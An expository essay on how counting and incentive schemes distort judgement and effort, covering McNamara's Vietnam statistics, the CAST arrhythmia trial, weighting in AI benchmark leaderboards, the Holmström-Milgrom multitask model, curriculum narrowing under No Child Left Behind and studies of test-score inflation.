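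By late 1966, however, McNamara was looking well beyond the body count. In a secret report that October, the *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he estimated that the enemy was losing more than 60,000 people a year, even allowing for exaggeration, but saw no sign that its morale was about to break. He wrote that it could more than replace its losses, and that the effort to win over the countryside had "if anything gone backward". His other evidence included closed railways, a smaller rice crop expected at market and villagers' belief that the government would not stay to protect them. He recommended levelling off both troop numbers and the bombing of the North.

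The biographer Philip Taubman dates McNamara's doubts even earlier. In Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life* (2025), Taubman explains that McNamara urged escalation in mid-1965 and within months concluded that the war could not be won militarily. Taubman's evidence includes a private diary kept by McNamara's closest adviser on Vietnam.

McNamara's public statements were very different. *McNamara at War*, Santel's (2025) review of the biography by Taubman and his brother, describes McNamara presenting Congress and the press with charts that always showed progress. George Ball, who argued against the war inside the administration, recalled that McNamara answered his objections with a barrage of statistics.

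The figures therefore don't seem to have deceived McNamara for long, but Congress and the public saw the charts while his doubts stayed in secret memoranda and private conversations. The McNamara fallacy also can't fully explain why he kept directing the war. Taubman attributes this largely to loyalty to Johnson and a belief that defeat would spread communism. Vietnam is better evidence that figures can keep objections from being heard than that they misled McNamara.

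### Heart drugs that improved the wrong number

Medicine offers a cleaner test, because researchers eventually measured what doctors had left out. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A portable recorder can count the beats within a day, but researchers need to follow hundreds of patients for months to find out whether a drug prevents deaths.

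The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, did this for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Patients first tried the medication, and the researchers admitted only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. By the measure doctors had been using, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the trial.

Echt and colleagues reported the deaths in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators had stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989, when the danger became clear.

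Doctors cared whether patients died, but they wrongly assumed that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths. A drug's total effect on survival includes the effect of suppressing those beats and of everything else it does to the body, which in this case apparently included triggering fatal heart rhythms. By judging each drug on extra beats alone, doctors in effect assumed that its other effects on survival were zero.

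### How an average gives a quality no weight

The same thing happens when an evaluator combines benchmark scores. Suppose 40% of an AI system's value lies in qualities a leaderboard measures, and 60% in qualities it doesn't.

| | Measured qualities | Other qualities | Leaderboard score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| System B | 75 | 65 | 75 | 69 |

System A's overall value is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60, and System B's is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 65 = 69. B is better, but the leaderboard ranks A first by 15 points because it gives the measured quality a weight of 1 instead of 0.4 and the unmeasured quality a weight of 0 instead of 0.6.

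Giving every system the same arbitrary score for its unmeasured qualities doesn't change the ranking. If an evaluator assumes 50 for both systems, A scores 66 overall and B scores 60, so A still comes first.

Leaving out a quality doesn't always change the ranking. With these scores, A would deserve first place if the measured qualities made up more than 62.5% of the value, or if B's lead on the other qualities were less than 10 points. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide when systems that do well on its tests also tend to do well on everything else. However, the leaderboard can't show whether they do.

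Real indexes have more components, but the arithmetic is the same. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. It combines ten tests in four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the score.

| Group | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Agents | Professional tasks such as preparing documents; simulated customer support for a telephone company |
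| Coding | Tasks at a computer's command line; scientific programming |
| General | Reasoning over long documents; factual knowledge; following instructions that a program can check |
| Scientific reasoning | Graduate-level science questions; very hard questions from many academic fields; research-level physics problems |

Coding alone gets a quarter of the weight, which fits the concentration on computing that Wang and colleagues found in agent benchmarks. No component tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests or helps a student to learn, so both have a weight of zero. The customer support test comes close to testing whether a model replies tactfully to an upset customer, but its grader checks whether the agent has solved the technical problem, so a rude agent can pass. Tone may have some influence on scores for the professional tasks, where a language model compares the finished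 work.

These omissions may not matter to someone choosing a programming assistant, but they matter more to a company that picks the model at the top of the table to answer complaints.

### The case for counting anyway

In his memoir, McNamara accepted that nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but still maintained that "things you can count, you ought to count". He also admitted that the reports he received were often misleading.

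CAST supports him on the value of counting. A doctor with 20 such patients could expect about 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and about 1.7 with them. One extra death among people who had already had heart attacks would hardly have seemed suspicious. The harm became clear only when researchers counted deaths in two large groups.

There is also broader evidence against relying on unaided judgement. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from formulas or statistical rules. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. However, researchers could check these predictions against a known outcome, which they can't do for judgements of tact.

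Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues in *How to Measure Anything* that people give up on measuring such qualities too easily. He counts any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement, so a measurement can be useful without being precise. One of his examples is the rule of five. If an evaluator asks five randomly chosen customers to rate a chatbot's tact, there is a 93.75% chance that the median rating among all customers lies between the lowest and highest of the five. The range misses the median only if all five ratings fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. The range may be wide, and it describes customers' opinions, which may not be all there is to tact, but it is still more informative than having no measurement.

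A rough measure could also correct the leaderboard in the example. Suppose a panel rates both systems' other qualities and happens to give A 7 points too many and B 7 too few. A's total would be 64.2 and B's 64.8, so B would still come first. Larger errors could put A first, and the hamlet grades for development show how poor a rough measure can be.

Hubbard also reports that, in the business decisions he has analysed, people tended to put the most effort into measuring what mattered least to the decision. His complaint is compatible with Yankelovich's, since Yankelovich did not object to counting. The serious error is to conclude that whatever is uncounted is unimportant or does not exist.

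An evaluator who leaves out tact only because it is hard to mark will produce the same ranking as one who thinks tact is worthless. Knowing that tact matters changes the decision only if the evaluator acts on it, such as by asking a few customers to read replies from the leading systems before choosing one.

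## How effort moves toward what is scored: theory and narrowed school curricula

An evaluator who ignores tact may choose the wrong chatbot without making any chatbot ruder. Rewarding high scores can do more harm, because it gives people a reason to work on what the score covers and neglect the rest. In schools, this is called reallocation, which means that teachers move effort from untested content to tested content. A 1991 economic model predicts when rewards will cause reallocation, and the No Child Left Behind Act later gave researchers a chance to check the prediction.

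### A teacher with two tasks

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used this argument to introduce their model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and thought a fixed wage would be better. The standard economic model was poorly suited to analyzing the opponents' worry, because the worker in it had only one task and could only do more or less of it.

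In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an agent (here, a teacher) works for a principal (the school authority). The teacher divides effort among several tasks. The authority can't observe this effort directly, but it can measure the results of some tasks, often with error. It pays a fixed wage plus a reward that rises with those measurements, and sets the reward knowing that teachers will respond in their own interest. The model also assumes that people enjoy their work up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed wage will still do a good deal, including work that no test covers.

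A small example shows how the model works. Let x be the teacher's effort on tested skills, y the effort on everything else, and b the reward for each unit of x. The teacher chooses x and y to make this total as large as possible:

9(x + y) + bx − (x² + y² + 2sxy)/2

The term 9(x + y) is the satisfaction of teaching, bx is the reward, and the fraction is the strain of the work, which grows faster as effort increases. When s is positive, the two tasks compete because work on one makes the other more tiring, as when a morning of test practice leaves a teacher with little energy for running a debate. When s is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

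The teacher adds effort to each task until the strain of one more unit equals the satisfaction and reward it brings. This gives two equations, x + sy = 9 + b for the tested skills and y + sx = 9 for everything else. If s is 0.5, then x = 6 + 4b/3 and y = 6 − 2b/3. Raising the reward therefore increases tested effort and reduces untested effort by half as much.

Suppose the authority values the result at 2√(xy). The teaching is then worthless if the teacher neglects either task completely, and any given amount of effort produces the most value when it is split equally.

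| Reward (b) | Tested effort (x) | Untested effort (y) | Total effort | Value to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 10.6 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

A small reward helps because the gain in tested work outweighs the loss of other work. The teaching is most valuable to the authority when the reward is 2.25, and any reward above 4.5 is worse than none. With a reward of 9, the teacher works 50% harder than on a fixed wage and puts three times as much effort into tested skills. The test results would look excellent, but the teaching would be worth nothing to the authority.

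The outcome is very different if s is −0.5. On a fixed wage the teacher puts 18 units of effort into each task. A reward of 3 for the tested task raises effort on it to 22, and effort on the untested task also rises, to 20, even though it earns no reward. This could happen if, for example, history is easier to teach to pupils who read well.

The sign of s therefore determines whether a reward draws effort away from untested work, and its size determines how strong a reward can safely be. In this example, the reward that gives the highest value for any s between 0 and 1 is 9(1 − s)²/(2s), which falls from 14.4 at s = 0.2 to 2.25 at s = 0.5 and 0.05 at s = 0.9. When s is 1, the teacher is in effect dividing a single stock of energy between the tasks, and even a tiny reward draws all of it to the tested skills. On a fixed wage, the same teacher would be content with any split, including the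 one the authority prefers.

Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of this last result and use it to explain why homeowners who hire a builder to remodel rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time. Delays are common and disruptive, and the completion date is easy to check. But homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder's effort away from them. If those qualities are essential and compete directly with speed, a fixed-price contract is best. Commercial buildings are more standardized, so buyers can monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality.

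The model also gives a formula for the best reward when the authority can't measure the untested work at all. With the strain formula used in the example, it is:

b = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − s²))

B₁ is the value of a little more tested work, and B₂ is the value of a little more untested work. Each extra unit of tested work displaces s units of untested work, so the numerator is the value of the work gained minus the value of the work lost. In the denominator, σ² is the amount of luck in the score and r is how much the teacher dislikes risk. The more the score depends on luck, the smaller the reward should be, because the authority has to compensate the teacher for an unpredictable income.

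This formula counts the teacher's strain as a loss, but the table does not. When s is 0.5 and scores involve no luck, the best reward is about 0.4, well below 2.25. The formula can give a negative reward if the displaced work is worth more than the tested work. A negative reward would pay teachers to do badly on purpose, so the authority would do better to offer no reward.

The value of s depends on what limits the teacher, although the example makes it look fixed. Reading and science compete directly for minutes in the school day unless the teacher combines them. Learning in the two subjects may not compete in the same way, since a pupil who reads better can get more from a science lesson. AI developers also have limited staff time and computing power, although a model may carry over some skills from the tasks they train it on to other tasks.

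### Noise and distortion

Whether a more accurate test would help a school authority solve the problem depends on a distinction that the economist George Baker developed in papers from 1992 and 2002. A measure is noisy if luck moves it up and down, and distorted if it responds to different things from those the authority values or gives them different weights.

Some noise is easy to reduce. A pupil may guess well or have a headache on the day, but much of this luck cancels out in the average for a class of 25. If each pupil's luck is independent, its typical effect on the class average is a fifth of its effect on one pupil's score. Averaging does not reduce distortion, however. If all 25 pupils have missed their science lessons to practise reading, the average reading score will be precise but will not measure how much science they have learned.

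In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) illustrates distortion with an agent who can raise the same measure either by doing the work the principal wants or by manipulation, which is worthless. Even though luck does not affect the measure, a strong reward leads the agent to do both, and the principal pays for both.

His real example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed its branch managers hard to sell more products to each customer. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts existed, so the bank's count of them could be accurate, but they brought in only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation.

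The distortion in a measure can be expressed as the angle between two arrows, one representing how much the principal values each task and the other how strongly the measure responds to each. The wider the angle, the more distorted the measure. If an authority values tested and untested skills equally, but the test responds only to the tested skills, the angle is 45 degrees. In a simple version of the model, where there is no risk, the tasks don't compete with each other, and people work only when rewarded, the best possible reward based on this test achieves 50% of the ideal benefit. If the test also responded to the other skills, but half as strongly, the figure would rise to 90%. An incomplete measure can therefore still be useful, provided that it responds at least partly to everything that matters.

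Noise and distortion can also combine. Holmström describes a salesperson whose employer can count sales exactly but can judge the firm's reputation only from customer feedback, which is unreliable because unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones. The employer can encourage care for reputation directly, by rewarding good feedback, or indirectly, by paying less for sales. The less reliable the feedback is, the more the employer has to use the indirect method. Holmström concludes that being able to measure a task exactly is not in itself a good reason to reward it strongly, because the right reward for one task depends on all the others.

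### What schools cut under No Child Left Behind

No Child Left Behind relied on penalties for schools rather than performance pay for individual teachers. Schools faced penalties for poor results in reading and mathematics, but not in science, history, art or music. If the other subjects competed with reading and mathematics for time, the model predicts that schools would spend less time on them.

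The best-known evidence that schools narrowed their curricula comes from *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008), by the Center on Education Policy, a Washington research group. The Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 349 school districts between November 2006 and February 2007. Officials in 62% of districts said that elementary schools had added time for reading or mathematics since 2001–02, and officials in 44% said that schools had also cut time for something else.

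| Subject or period | Districts reporting a cut | Average cut where it happened (minutes a week) | Share of earlier time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 | 32% |
| Science | 28% | 75 | 33% |
| Recess | 20% | 50 | 28% |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 | 35% |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 | 35% |

Many districts cut more than one subject. In the districts that made cuts, the combined loss averaged 145 minutes a week, nearly a third of the time those subjects had before. When the first results came out, Klein (2007), in *Survey*, reported a loss of about 141 minutes, a figure that still circulates. The Center on Education Policy later revised its data and now gives 141 minutes as the average increase in reading. More than half of districts did not report adding time for the tested subjects at the expense of others, so neither total describes a typical American school. Averaged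 over all districts, the loss was about 64 minutes a week.

These figures also rely on officials' memories of how schools had used their time five years earlier. The center's surveys suggest the answers were unstable. Davis (2006), in *Study*, reported that 71% of districts in the previous year's survey said they had cut other subjects. A real fall from 71% to 44% in a year seems unlikely, so the wording of the questions or the choice of districts probably explains much of the difference.

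Teachers reported fewer cuts to arts education. Eduwonk (2009), an education policy blog, quotes a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. About 90% of elementary teachers said that time for arts education had stayed the same between 2004–05 and 2006–07, about 7% said it had fallen and about 4% said it had risen. Eduwonk took this as a reason to doubt the Center on Education Policy. The two studies are easier to reconcile than Eduwonk suggests, because the law took effect in 2002, so schools could have made their cuts before 2004, and only 16% of districts in the center's survey had reported cutting art and music.

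Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, measured the change better by using a federal survey that asks teachers how many hours they currently spend on each subject, without asking what caused any change. The survey ran in 1993–94, 1999–2000, 2003–04 and 2007–08, before and after the law. They pointed out that asking people how a law has affected them can influence the answer, and that surveys of that kind have no earlier data and no comparison group.

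They also needed a comparison group, which was hard to find because the law applied to the whole country at once. But some states had already introduced similar testing and penalties in the 1990s, so the law changed less for them. The researchers estimated the trend in each group of states before 2002 and compared how far each group departed from it afterwards. If only the states new to accountability departed from their trend, the law was probably responsible.

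The law raised the share of academic time spent on reading and mathematics by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 minutes a week. The share fell by 1.7 points for science and 1.9 points for social studies, about a seventh of the time each had before. Total time for the four subjects did not change detectably, so schools seem to have made time for the extra reading and mathematics largely by teaching less science and social studies. In schools where more than half of pupils qualified for free lunches, the share for social studies fell by 3.5 points, or about a quarter of its time.

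These results agree surprisingly well with the officials' memories. Averaged over all districts, the Center on Education Policy's cuts come to about 27 minutes a week in social studies and 21 in science. The shifts that Dee and colleagues found come to about 25 and 22 minutes. The agreement is partly luck, since one study measured all change over five years and the other only the change due to the law, and the science estimate is uncertain. But it suggests that the officials were roughly right about how much time these two subjects had lost, even if they couldn't know why.

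Dee and colleagues' data cover only teachers who teach several subjects to the same class, and only the four academic subjects, so they can't show what happened to music or recess. The comparison states may also have changed their timetables in response to the new law, in which case the true effect was larger than estimated.

Timetables don't show what happened within lessons. Au, in *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control*, combined 49 qualitative studies, most of which relied on watching lessons or interviewing teachers. Most commonly, schools narrowed the curriculum to tested subjects, broke knowledge into pieces that matched the test, and relied more on lecturing. In a sizeable minority of cases, teachers instead covered more content, connected topics and gave pupils more chance to work together. Au concluded that much depended on the design of the test. These studies show that narrowing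 isn't inevitable, as the model also implies, but they can't show how common each pattern was nationally, because researchers tend to choose qualitative cases that are interesting.

The narrowing was not necessarily harmful. The value formula in the example assumes that the authority cares equally about tested and untested work and that the teacher starts with a good balance between them. Some educators thought schools had started with a bad balance. In Klein's report, the education professor Sandra Stotsky defended the emphasis on reading and mathematics by asking, "If you can't read, what can you do?" In Manzo (2008), *Analysis Finds Time Stolen From Other Subjects for Math, Reading*, even the Center on Education Policy's president, Jack Jennings, called the survey's conclusion solid but said it wasn't clear whether the extra time was good or bad.

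### Pupils near the pass mark

Teachers can also reallocate effort among pupils. No Child Left Behind judged schools mainly by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark, which each state set. A school gained nothing by helping a pupil who stayed below the mark, or one who would have passed anyway.

If the pass mark is 60 and an hour of extra help raises any pupil's score by one point, three hours would take a pupil from 57 to 60, adding one pass. The same three hours would take another pupil from 30 to 33 and a third from 85 to 88. All three would learn the same amount, but only the first would raise the school's pass rate. A teacher who wants to raise that rate has to give the time to pupils just below the mark, whom American teachers call "bubble kids". Researchers call this triage, after the way doctors in an emergency decide whom to treat first.

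Triage is a clear case of distortion because it would occur even if the test measured every pupil's knowledge perfectly. It comes from turning scores into a pass rate. If the state had judged schools by their average score, the three hours would have counted equally for each pupil.

Dee and colleagues describe a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which educators in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania said that schools concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. According to Education Week, most teachers in the same study agreed that struggling pupils were getting better opportunities, but at least half worried that high achievers weren't getting challenging enough work. These are the opinions of teachers who knew what the law was meant to do.

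Test scores provide stronger evidence, but the findings conflict. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found gains in Chicago for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. Dee and colleagues cite this work and a study by John Krieg as evidence that accountability may have done nothing for pupils far from the pass mark, or even harmed them. But Dee and Jacob found in national data that both low- and high-performing pupils gained in mathematics.

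The findings could all be correct. The national data compare whole states, and a general improvement in mathematics teaching could have hidden some triage within schools. Pass marks also varied widely between states. Where the mark was low, the pupils just below it were among the weakest in the class, so triage would have helped low achievers. A high mark would have directed help toward pupils already doing fairly well.

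### Gains in mathematics and science

The improvement in mathematics is the best evidence in favour of No Child Left Behind. Using the same comparison between states, Dee and Jacob found that the law raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the median to about the 59th percentile. Black and Hispanic pupils and those from poorer families gained the most. The scores came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it. This makes the gain more credible than one on the states' own tests, where scores can rise faster than learning.

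Fourth-graders' reading scores did not improve detectably, although reading got most of the extra time. The increase in mathematics time was too small to distinguish from zero. Lesson time is evidently a poor guide to how much pupils learn. Teachers may have used their mathematics lessons better, for instance by following the state's curriculum more closely. Reading may also be harder for a school to improve because it depends heavily on vocabulary and knowledge that children pick up at home.

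Effort may not fully explain the mathematics gain either. Dee and colleagues estimate that the law led districts to spend about $570 more per pupil each year by 2008, and that it raised teachers' pay and the share of teachers with a master's degree. The two-task model doesn't include this extra money, and the comparison between states can't separate its effects from those of the pressure on schools. Dee and Jacob (2010) considered the gains a reasonable return on the spending, though they described their evidence for this as qualified.

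Science is a better test of the model because schools were cutting it. If s is positive for learning as well as for time, pupils' knowledge of science should have fallen. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, uses the fact that very similar schools could face very different risks of failing because each state wrote its own detailed rules. It finds that pressure from the law had positive or neutral effects on achievement in science, reading and mathematics. An earlier version specifies that the exams were low-stakes. Dee and colleagues report that reading and science scores were up to 0.07 standard deviations higher when a school was on the margin of meeting its target.

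Science scores can rise while science lessons get shorter for at least two reasons. One is that the tasks can help each other, as in the example when s is −0.5. Pupils who read and calculate better can learn more from each science lesson and understand the questions on a science test. The other is that accountability pressure can increase total effort. Reback and colleagues found that teachers without permanent posts worked longer hours than their colleagues if they taught a grade whose results counted. Extra preparation at home doesn't have to reduce the time spent on science lessons. Schools can also teach for longer. Dee and colleagues cite a Florida study by Rouse and colleagues, based on surveys of principals, which found that accountability pressure led schools to increase total teaching time. The national data showed no such increase in the four academic subjects.

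Schools under pressure also moved time away from whole-class teaching and toward specialist teachers in the tested subjects. Holmström and Milgrom had suggested that giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people could protect the unmeasured ones, since a teacher responsible only for science can't neglect it to raise reading scores. That protection is incomplete if the head teacher can still shorten the science lesson.

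The evidence on pupils' motivation, which is harder to measure than science, is also more favourable than opponents of testing had feared. Reback and colleagues found positive or neutral effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning. Dee and colleagues found that teachers in states new to accountability reported fewer problems with absence, lateness and apathy. The improvement was about 0.22 standard deviations, but it was not statistically significant in a simpler analysis that ignored earlier trends, so it may not be real.

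For learning in science, then, s seems to have been close to zero or negative, even though science and reading competed for time. But the cuts were fairly small on average, and the result may have been different in schools that lost 75 minutes of science a week. The findings also can't be generalized to every untested subject. Better reading and arithmetic should help with science, but they are less likely to help a child learn to play an instrument. They might help with history, which requires a good deal of reading, but none of these results includes a history test, and social studies was the subject that schools cut most often.

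## How school test scores rose faster than learning

If a school cuts history to make room for mathematics, its pupils may at least learn more mathematics. But teachers can raise mathematics scores by more than pupils' knowledge improves, which is called score inflation. How much of a gain reflects learning depends largely on how teachers prepare pupils for the test.

### Seven kinds of test preparation

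In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) suggested classifying test preparation by whether the gains it produces are likely to be real. In a 2006 handbook chapter on school accountability, Koretz and Hamilton distinguished seven kinds of preparation.

| Kind | Example | Is the gain real? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Adding an after-school mathematics class | Yes |
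| Working harder | Planning lessons more carefully | Yes |
| Working more effectively | Finding a better way to explain fractions | Yes |
| Reallocation | Spending more time on algebra and less on geometry | Depends on what the teacher cuts |
| Alignment | Changing lessons to match the state's official standards | Depends on what the teacher cuts |
| Coaching | Practising the one type of graph that the test always uses | Mostly not |
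| Cheating | Correcting pupils' answer sheets | No |

Reallocation can happen within a subject as well as between subjects. Suppose a mathematics course has 100 equally important topics and the test regularly covers 40 of them. Pupils understand 20 of the tested topics and 30 of the others, so they know 50 topics and score 50%. Their teacher then concentrates on the tested topics, and pupils now understand 30 of those and 20 of the others. Their score rises to 75%, although they still know 50 topics.

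The same change can produce a real gain if the teacher drops something that hardly matters. Suppose the ten forgotten topics were obsolete methods of calculation. Pupils then went from knowing 40 of the 90 useful topics to knowing 50, or from 44% to 56%. That is a real gain of about 11 percentage points, but the score rose by 25, so more than half of its increase is still inflation.

Aligning lessons with a state's standards, its list of what pupils should learn in each grade, can also inflate test scores. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) argues that alignment is not enough to prevent inflation, even though the state considers the emphasized content important. Spending more time on that content leaves less time for something else, and a test that matches the standards still contains only a sample of what they cover.

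A little coaching can make a score more accurate. Pupils who have never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet may score below what they know, and ten minutes of practice fixes that. Further practice with the format raises scores without teaching pupils anything about the subject. When Kentucky introduced a new state test in the 1990s, teachers attributed the first gains in their schools much more to familiarity with the test and test preparation than to better knowledge (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, 1996).

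### How a subject shrinks to a few predictable questions

Teachers can reallocate or coach only if they can guess what the test will contain. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) describes how a subject is narrowed in several steps to make a test. The Pythagorean theorem, which relates the sides of a right-angled triangle, illustrates this.

| Step | What might remain |
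|---|---|
| Domain | Everything worth knowing about triangles, including why the theorem is true and when to use it |
| Standards | Understanding the theorem, explaining a proof and finding unknown lengths |
| Tested standards | Finding unknown lengths |
| Items | Finding unknown lengths when all the sides are whole numbers |

According to the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of a right triangle's two shorter sides add up to the square of its longest side. If the shorter sides are 3 and 4, then 9 + 16 = 25, and the longest side is 5. Most pairs of whole numbers don't give a whole number for the longest side. Shorter sides of 2 and 3, for example, give √13, or about 3.6, which is awkward to calculate by hand. Test writers therefore tend to use the few small sets of whole numbers that fit, especially 3:4:5 and 5:12:13.

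Once a teacher notices this, pupils can memorize the two sets and write 13 when they see sides of 5 and 12, without squaring anything. They will get the usual items right, and they can handle a triangle with sides of 6 and 8 if they have learned to double the numbers. But they won't know what to do when the sides are 2 and 3, and they may write 5 for a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 even if it has no right angle.

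A test has to narrow its subject, but this does little harm if teachers can't predict which parts it will include. Koretz's magazine editor could rely on a 40-word test because the applicants didn't know which words would be on it. Scores are likely to become inflated when the test leaves out the same parts of the subject every year.

### Checking one test against another

Pupils who have learned more mathematics, rather than only memorized the 3:4:5 ratio for right triangles, should do better on other mathematics tests too. Researchers therefore compare gains on a high-stakes state test with gains on an audit test, usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

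For each state, subject and grade, NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of the subject than one pupil could finish. Trained administrators give the test instead of class teachers, and schools and pupils receive no scores. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) calls NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because officials must still answer publicly for their state's results.

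State tests and NAEP use different scales, so researchers compare gains by dividing each one by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. If a state test rises by 0.4 standard deviations and NAEP by 0.1, the difference is 0.3. That difference may include score inflation, learning that only the state test covers, and measurement error. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warn that even real gains carry over only partly from one test to another. They consider this simple comparison useful only when the difference is very large.

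### A district that changed its test

The first detailed study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), examined third-graders in a large, poor urban district that published its schools' results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to a similar one. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools as an audit.

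The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means a pupil did as well as a typical American third-grader in the seventh month of the school year.

| Mathematics test | Score in the middle-ranking school |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (the last year the district used it) | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, 1990 (given by the researchers) | 3.8 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, partly because the new test compared pupils with a stronger national group. They recovered within a few years. The published results made it look as if mathematics had improved since 1987, but pupils given the old test were about four months behind those of 1986. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted both tests to similar national norms, pupils in 1990 were about six months further ahead on the new test than on the old one. Teachers seem to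 have stopped preparing pupils for the old test and started preparing them for the new one.

The researchers also wrote their own test, which matched the content of the district's new test but used other formats, including open-ended questions. Because these formats are harder, the researchers used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on the same scale. The district's pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the researchers' test than on the district's.

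The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old reading test had also fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the middle-ranking school scored about the same on the old and new tests. Reading scores on the new test had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little recent gain to inflate.

Such studies are rare because officials have little to gain from them. Many districts refused to take part in this one, and another withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared being identified. In Cech (2008), *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*, Koretz explains how hard it is to ask a state's education chief for permission to find out "whether your test scores are inflated".

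### Kentucky, Texas and New York

NAEP avoids this problem because its state results are public. In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz and Barron used NAEP to check Kentucky's gains. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on NAEP. Cech reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Kentucky had designed its test to measure much the same things as NAEP, so differences in content explain the gap less convincingly there than they would elsewhere.

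Scores on Texas's state test rose so much in the 1990s that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with Texas pupils' gains on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP. Across subjects and groups, gains on the state test were roughly two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

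The score gap between white and black pupils, an important political issue, shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on the state test. Part of the apparent narrowing could have come from the state test being too easy, since pupils who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve.

Some of the gains in Texas were real, even though mathematics scores were inflated. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores there on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase.

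Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the researchers' tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on the researchers' mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.02. This could happen if some schools prepared pupils for the state test much more intensively than others. The researchers did not choose the schools to represent Texas and were reluctant to generalize.

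In New York, gains on the state test were about seven times as large as gains on NAEP in grade 8 and three times as large in grade 4. According to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, an analysis led by Koretz found that pupils who hadn't learned much between 2007 and 2009 looked as though they had. Koretz named two possible causes, score inflation and a technical error in how the state produced its scores.

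These ratios can be misleading. If NAEP scores rise by 0.01 standard deviations and state test scores by 0.07, the state gain is seven times as large, but the difference is small. If NAEP scores fall, the ratio has no sensible meaning. The difference between the two gains, in standard deviations, is a better measure of possible score inflation.

### State tests since 2009

*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most complete comparison, covers 2009 to 2024. It compares two-year changes on NAEP and state tests in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8. States change their tests often, and the researchers could calculate a state trend in only about half of the possible cases. They also excluded 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic, leaving 628 pairs of trends.

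On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If the gap accumulated, it would reach 0.25 standard deviations after ten years, but few states keep the same test that long. Since 2015, state scores have risen by an average of 0.03 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.02.

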